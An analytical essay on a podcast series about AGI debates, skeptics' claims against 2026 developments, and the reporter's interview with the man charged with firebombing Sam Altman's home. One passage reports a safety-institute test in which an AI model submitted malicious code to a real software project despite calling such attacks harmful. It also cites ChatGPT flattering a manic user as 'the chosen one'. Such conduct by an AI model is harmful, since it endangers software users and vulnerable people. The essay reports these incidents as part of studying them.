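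### The skeptics and the politicians

The February 2026 episode has one guest for each kind of doubt. Ed Zitron, who writes a technology newsletter and runs a public relations firm, thinks the whole business is a con. In his view, companies use the word "AI" to attract investment, and warnings like Hinton's help them by making their products sound powerful. *AI's Loudest Critic Argues with His Soul, Not His Brain*, a hostile commentary on the episode from Things I Know Nothing About, quotes him as saying, "We are at the limits of what these things can do."

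When Mills brought up private emails from 2017 in which OpenAI's founders discussed their fears about AGI, Zitron replied with an insult. The emails are good evidence that the founders meant what they said, though they could still be wrong. "Things I Know Nothing About" also cites a WIRED profile on Zitron's own work for AI companies, but neither a critic's income nor Hinton's motives can settle whether a product works.

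Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, accepts that AGI is possible but thinks language models can't get there without new ideas. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he also writes that nobody can guarantee that a given system will be honest or harmless, and he calls for substantive regulation, which puts him near the scouts on policy.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that even transformative technologies take 50 or 60 years to spread fully through society, because organisations change slowly, and he expects the same of AI. One reply is that earlier machines could not help with their own adoption, whereas an AI that does a whole job might need less reorganisation around it. A more serious objection is that the intelligence explosion, if it happens, would start inside an AI laboratory and wouldn't have to wait for hospitals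 and insurance companies to adopt AI.

The two political interviews focus more on who should have a say in AGI than on whether it is coming. Ezra Klein talks about the role of government and which disruptions matter most. According to Longview, Steve Bannon wants to force the leading laboratories to be open about their work, and wants to stop the federal government from overriding state oversight. He warns of "techno-feudalism", in which the public pays for the technology and loses its jobs to it.

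### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Zitron's claim about limits failed within months. When the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, humans could solve all of it and the best models scored under 1 per cent, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3*. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On 2 December Anthropic posted a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question that had been open for decades. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

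His argument about money is better supported. In June, on Newcomer Podcast's *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he argued that AI brings no real return on investment and that subscription prices hide what it costs to run. "No return" is an overstatement, but McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that only 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before.

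Marcus's argument is harder to judge, because the new models reason and use tools in ways that early chatbots did not, and he could count those changes as the new ideas he was asking for. His point about reliability stands. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) adds that the model, when asked separately, often said that such an attack would be harmful. Soares describes the same gap between knowledge and behavior in episode 6, where he says ChatGPT knows that a manic user needs sleep but tells him he is the chosen one.

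Narayanan's argument has held up best so far, since models improved far faster in 2026 than offices changed. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 53 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent said they used it daily. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI.

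Roose reported in 2025 that insiders expected AGI within two to five years, or between 2027 and 2030. MacAskill's guess in The Last Invention was the early 2030s. It is too early to judge either forecast, but other forecasters have moved towards the early end of Roose's range. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

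The group's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Google DeepMind's experience is less clear. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

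## Mills's own views, and his interview with the man charged with attacking Sam Altman

Mills makes no forecast of his own. In Digital Disruption's *How AI Will Save Humanity* (2025), an interview from late November, he said that predicting the future isn't his job and that journalists have "been so bad at that" they should give it up. The title is the show's, and "We're all going to die!!!!", a topic heading from The Fifth Column, isn't Mills's prediction either. He said that investors have come to believe AGI will work, but that it is too soon to say whether they are right.

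He said researchers in the 1960s also thought they were about ten years from a thinking machine, and sounded much like people today. Some days he thinks chatbots might be like the electric lights at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, whose visitors could never have imagined Wi-Fi, but on other days he is "not so sure".

Mills is firmer about the present. He called the economic disruption "obviously a reality" and said it was coming much faster than people think. He could find no evidence for Ed Zitron's view that language models can't really do anything, since businesses were already building them into their basic operations. He also expected fears of an investment bubble to prove right in one way or another. These opinions are consistent, because a useful technology can still attract too much money. But they have little bearing on AGI, since Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread over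 decades, could agree with all of them.

### From "doomer scout" to an open mind

When Mills began reporting the series, most of his friends were doomers and his circle was biased against accelerationists. Around April or May 2025, he was "a little bit more doomer scout". By November he had decided to keep "a complete open mind". He said he could imagine each camp's future coming true, and that people in all three camps knew far more about the technology than he did.

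So he moved towards the accelerationists, though he did not become one. He thinks two of their arguments are good. The first, which he associates with Peter Thiel, is that too much caution has left society stagnant, and Mills gives New York's lack of progress as an example. The second is Alex Williams's hope that machines will free people from miserable jobs, which Mills finds "quite persuasive". Some accelerationists also told him that conversations with AI could replace endless scrolling on social media, and he said he was "rooting for them".

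None of this rebuts the doomers, because someone can think that New York builds too little and that nobody should have to work in a mine, and still refuse a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. Mills thinks the doomers have become better at making their case, while the accelerationists have put less work into theirs because they are winning. He seems to have warmed more to the accelerationists' goals than to their reasons for thinking those goals are safe to pursue.

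His deference to expertise also has limits. The experts disagree, and knowing how a neural network works doesn't settle how much risk other people should have to accept.

Mills is open about a bias in the other direction. He grew up in a fundamentalist faith, believing that God's apocalypse would probably come in his lifetime, and after leaving it he developed "an allergy to anything apocalyptic", which he tries to correct for. Existential risk interests him more than any other part of the subject, partly because the people warning about it are experienced scientists, some of whom spent decades building the technology.

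### Whether the executives mean it

Geoff Nielson, who hosts Digital Disruption, suggested that AI executives sound like a cigarette company advertising that every brand but its own is deadly. Mills disagreed. "Maybe I'm too gullible," he said, but he takes people at their word when their actions seem to match it. Former OpenAI employees had told him that staff there talked over lunch about whether they might destroy the world.

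Mills thinks Altman, Musk, Amodei and Hassabis went from warning about AGI to racing for it because they sincerely believed they had to build it first, not because of greed. He sums up their belief as "acceleration is salvation". He adds, "I'm not sure I believe it", but he thinks critics should treat it like a religious belief, which they can dispute without assuming the believer is pretending.

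What employees say over lunch is good evidence about them, but weaker evidence about the people who run the company. Altman also does worse on Mills's own test than Mills acknowledges. Mills recalled that Altman asked Congress to regulate AI in 2023, and that when Altman returned in May 2025, the hearing was almost entirely about beating China. Sincerity and self-interest can also coexist, since a man who believes the world needs him to win the AI race has little reason to question that belief while investors are funding him.

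### What he wants done

Mills wants a public debate. He told Nielson that a large part of the economy now depends on these men's change of mind, and that the public has yet to argue properly about whether this is "the right path". He thought it was a good time for that debate because the issue had not yet divided people by party. He did not endorse any law, moratorium or testing regime. He explains the scouts' list of preparations with some enthusiasm but does not adopt it as his own.

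That restraint suits a reporter who wants every camp to trust him, but its effects aren't entirely neutral. In the same interview, Mills said that AI would become harder to unplug as businesses came to rely on it. If so, a long debate without a decision favours the companies, which keep building in the meantime, and Soares and Leahy would want to know when the debate is supposed to end.

### "Discord Dan"

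In January 2026 Mills was working on a story about political violence for the series. According to Longview, he and his colleague Seth Temple Andrews found a user called Butlerian Jihad on a Discord chat server named Stop AI. In the *Dune* novels, the Butlerian Jihad is a holy war against thinking machines. The user had asked whether the group would ban him for talking about violence. When one of Longview's reporters asked him to elaborate, he wrote that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs". He meant Luigi Mangione, who was charged with murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson.

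To the team's surprise, Daniel Moreno-Gama agreed to an interview, which Mills recorded remotely in late January. Moreno-Gama was a 19-year-old Texan who worked part-time and took community college classes. On the recording, Mills calls him "Discord Dan".

In The Last Invention's *Sam Altman's Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026), the man charged with attacking Altman describes how he came to his beliefs. He had argued in YouTube comment sections since childhood, first as a fan of the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro and later as a supporter of Bernie Sanders. ChatGPT appeared when he was in his second year of high school, and at first he thought it was "the greatest thing on earth" because it would do his homework. Then he looked into how it worked and found videos of Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy. He hoped Yudkowsky was wrong but never found a rebuttal that satisfied him. Mills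 had told a similar story in Rabbit Hole, about another young man persuaded partly through YouTube.

Moreno-Gama began warning his family. His mother suggested that he join an organisation, and he said that in 2024 he joined PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. He called himself an "AI safetyist" and had no objection to chatbots, but he wanted limits on new data centres. When Mills pointed out that nobody had voted on the printing press or the light bulb, Moreno-Gama replied that Gutenberg and Edison had not announced a one in four chance of killing everyone.

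Mills then asked what people should be willing to do if lawmakers failed to act. Moreno-Gama said they should exhaust all peaceful means before even thinking about violence. Mills asked whether they had to stop extinction by whatever means necessary. After a long pause, Moreno-Gama said, "no comment." He described the "Luigi" message as a provocation, not a threat.

Moreno-Gama answered no when asked about killing Altman, but his reasons were practical. He said the companies had unlimited resources and one person wouldn't make much difference. The wording of the question may have encouraged this answer. Mills says in his newsletter that he asked whether someone *should* kill Altman, but in the episode he asks whether it would be *wise*, which invites an answer about tactics. The two versions also differ in where Moreno-Gama says, "Not too many people would do it." Mills writes that this was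 the reply to his last question, about whether many others wanted violence. In the edited episode, the words directly follow the answer about Altman.

Moreno-Gama also told Mills that he disagreed with what Mangione had done but found it interesting that so many people "were able to excuse it". Someone who objects to violence only because one attacker can't achieve much alone might start to wonder whether he could inspire others, and his objection could then disappear.

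### The attack and the criminal case

Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco early on 10 April 2026. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break in and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt.

Federal prosecutors charged him on 13 April with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that he travelled from Texas to kill Altman. It also describes a document he was allegedly carrying, which called for the killing of AI executives and investors and for others to join him. If he wrote it, the appeal to others was an answer to his own remark that one person makes little difference. The department adds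 that he is presumed innocent until proven guilty.

California is prosecuting him separately. On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to two counts of attempted murder and nine other state charges, according to The Next Web (2026). Those eleven charges and the two federal ones add up to the 13 felony counts Mills mentions. The state charges carry sentences between 19 years and life, and the federal ones up to 30 years more.

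His public defender, Diamond Ward, calls the incident a property crime at best and says prosecutors are exploiting the mental illness of a vulnerable young man. She says he is autistic and was in an acute mental health crisis. At a detention hearing, Ward said he had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis, Courthouse News reported. A prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. His parents did not respond to Mills's interview request but released a statement describing him as a loving person who had recently been suffering from a mental illness.

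Mills thought he seemed "an earnest, cogent 19-year-old" and invited listeners to judge his state of mind for themselves, "at least in January". The interview took place before the psychiatric treatment began and more than two months before the attack, so it can't show his mental state in April.

*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned the defendant's hotel, in case she had helped him, but had not established that anyone did. His lawyers were then seeking mental health diversion, which in California allows some defendants to receive treatment instead of going to trial. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported that by 8 July they had paused that effort, although he had a qualifying diagnosis. Ward now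 said the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, and no verdict in either case had been reported by early December.

Longview presented the accusation as fact before a court had ruled on it. The episode came out on 16 April, before the accused man had entered a plea, and its title calls him "Sam Altman's Attacker". In the newsletter, Mills writes that he "attacked" the house and the headquarters, without an "allegedly". *I Spoke to the Man Accused of Trying to Kill Sam Altman* (Mills, 2026), the longer version for The Free Press, has a more careful headline.

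### Condemnation and blame

PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". By its account, Moreno-Gama was much less involved with the group than he says he was. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined the group's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He held no role and attended no events. Both accounts could be honest, since a teenager who joins a movement's chat server may feel that he is part of the movement.

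Mills reported that Yudkowsky also strongly condemned the attack and, like other safety advocates, urged impressionable young people not to copy it. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

Some people in Silicon Valley nevertheless accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) includes a milder charge, that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young followers even if nobody calls for violence. It also quotes Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath and warns against conflating violent groups with those that want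 regulation or a pause.

In the interview, Moreno-Gama named the people whose arguments alarmed him, so those arguments played some part. But a great many people have watched the same videos without attacking anyone, and the videos can't explain what made him different. If alarming language is to blame, the industry shares the blame, because before Moreno-Gama was a teenager, Altman and Musk were already warning in public that AI might end humanity. Casey Newton made a related point in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. He condemned the violence, but when Altman asked the public to tone down the debate, Newton asked who had inflamed it.

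### Mills's reading

Mills thinks that Moreno-Gama's fears "are not fringe". He writes that many leading researchers, and even some of the chief executives Moreno-Gama allegedly targeted, see the risk much as he does. Several of them have given estimates similar to the one in four figure, but fewer share his belief that AGI would *probably* end the human race. Agreeing about the danger doesn't commit anyone to violence, and the researchers who share his fear don't advocate it.

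Mills then adds an economic explanation, writing that existential fear has always needed a face and that many young people who feel locked out of the economy see AI as the reason they can't get a job and billionaires are getting rich. That may help explain the anonymous users who praised the attack online, but it doesn't fit Moreno-Gama very well. When Mills asked him whether he mainly feared economic disruption, an AI dictatorship or extinction, he said "definitely the latter". Newton mentions a case in which other grievances may have mattered more. A few days before the attack on Altman's house, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers".

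The episode sometimes blurs the line PauseAI wants to keep. It mixes Moreno-Gama's account of his conversion with clips of Yudkowsky at his most frightening. When Moreno-Gama says he joined PauseAI, listeners immediately hear protesters chanting "Stop AI" and demanding a permanent ban on AGI. They could easily conclude that he was in the crowd, and the condemnations come only near the end.

There is also a case against broadcasting the interview at all, because prosecutors say Moreno-Gama wanted followers and Longview gave him twenty minutes of airtime six days after the attack. The episode names nobody from his alleged list of targets except Altman, but it quotes a line about leading others by example and part of a letter to Altman, when a summary would have told listeners as much. The interview itself is easier to defend. Most of what the public learns about an accused attacker's motives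 comes from lawyers and police after an arrest, whereas Moreno-Gama spoke before he had a case to defend, to a reporter who pressed him. Mills believes it is the only recorded interview with him.

Longview's reporters had read a message about "Luigi-ing" executives and had heard the man who wrote it decline to rule out violence. Neither the episode nor the newsletter says whether they told anyone or stayed in touch with him between the interview and the attack, or whether they discussed doing either.
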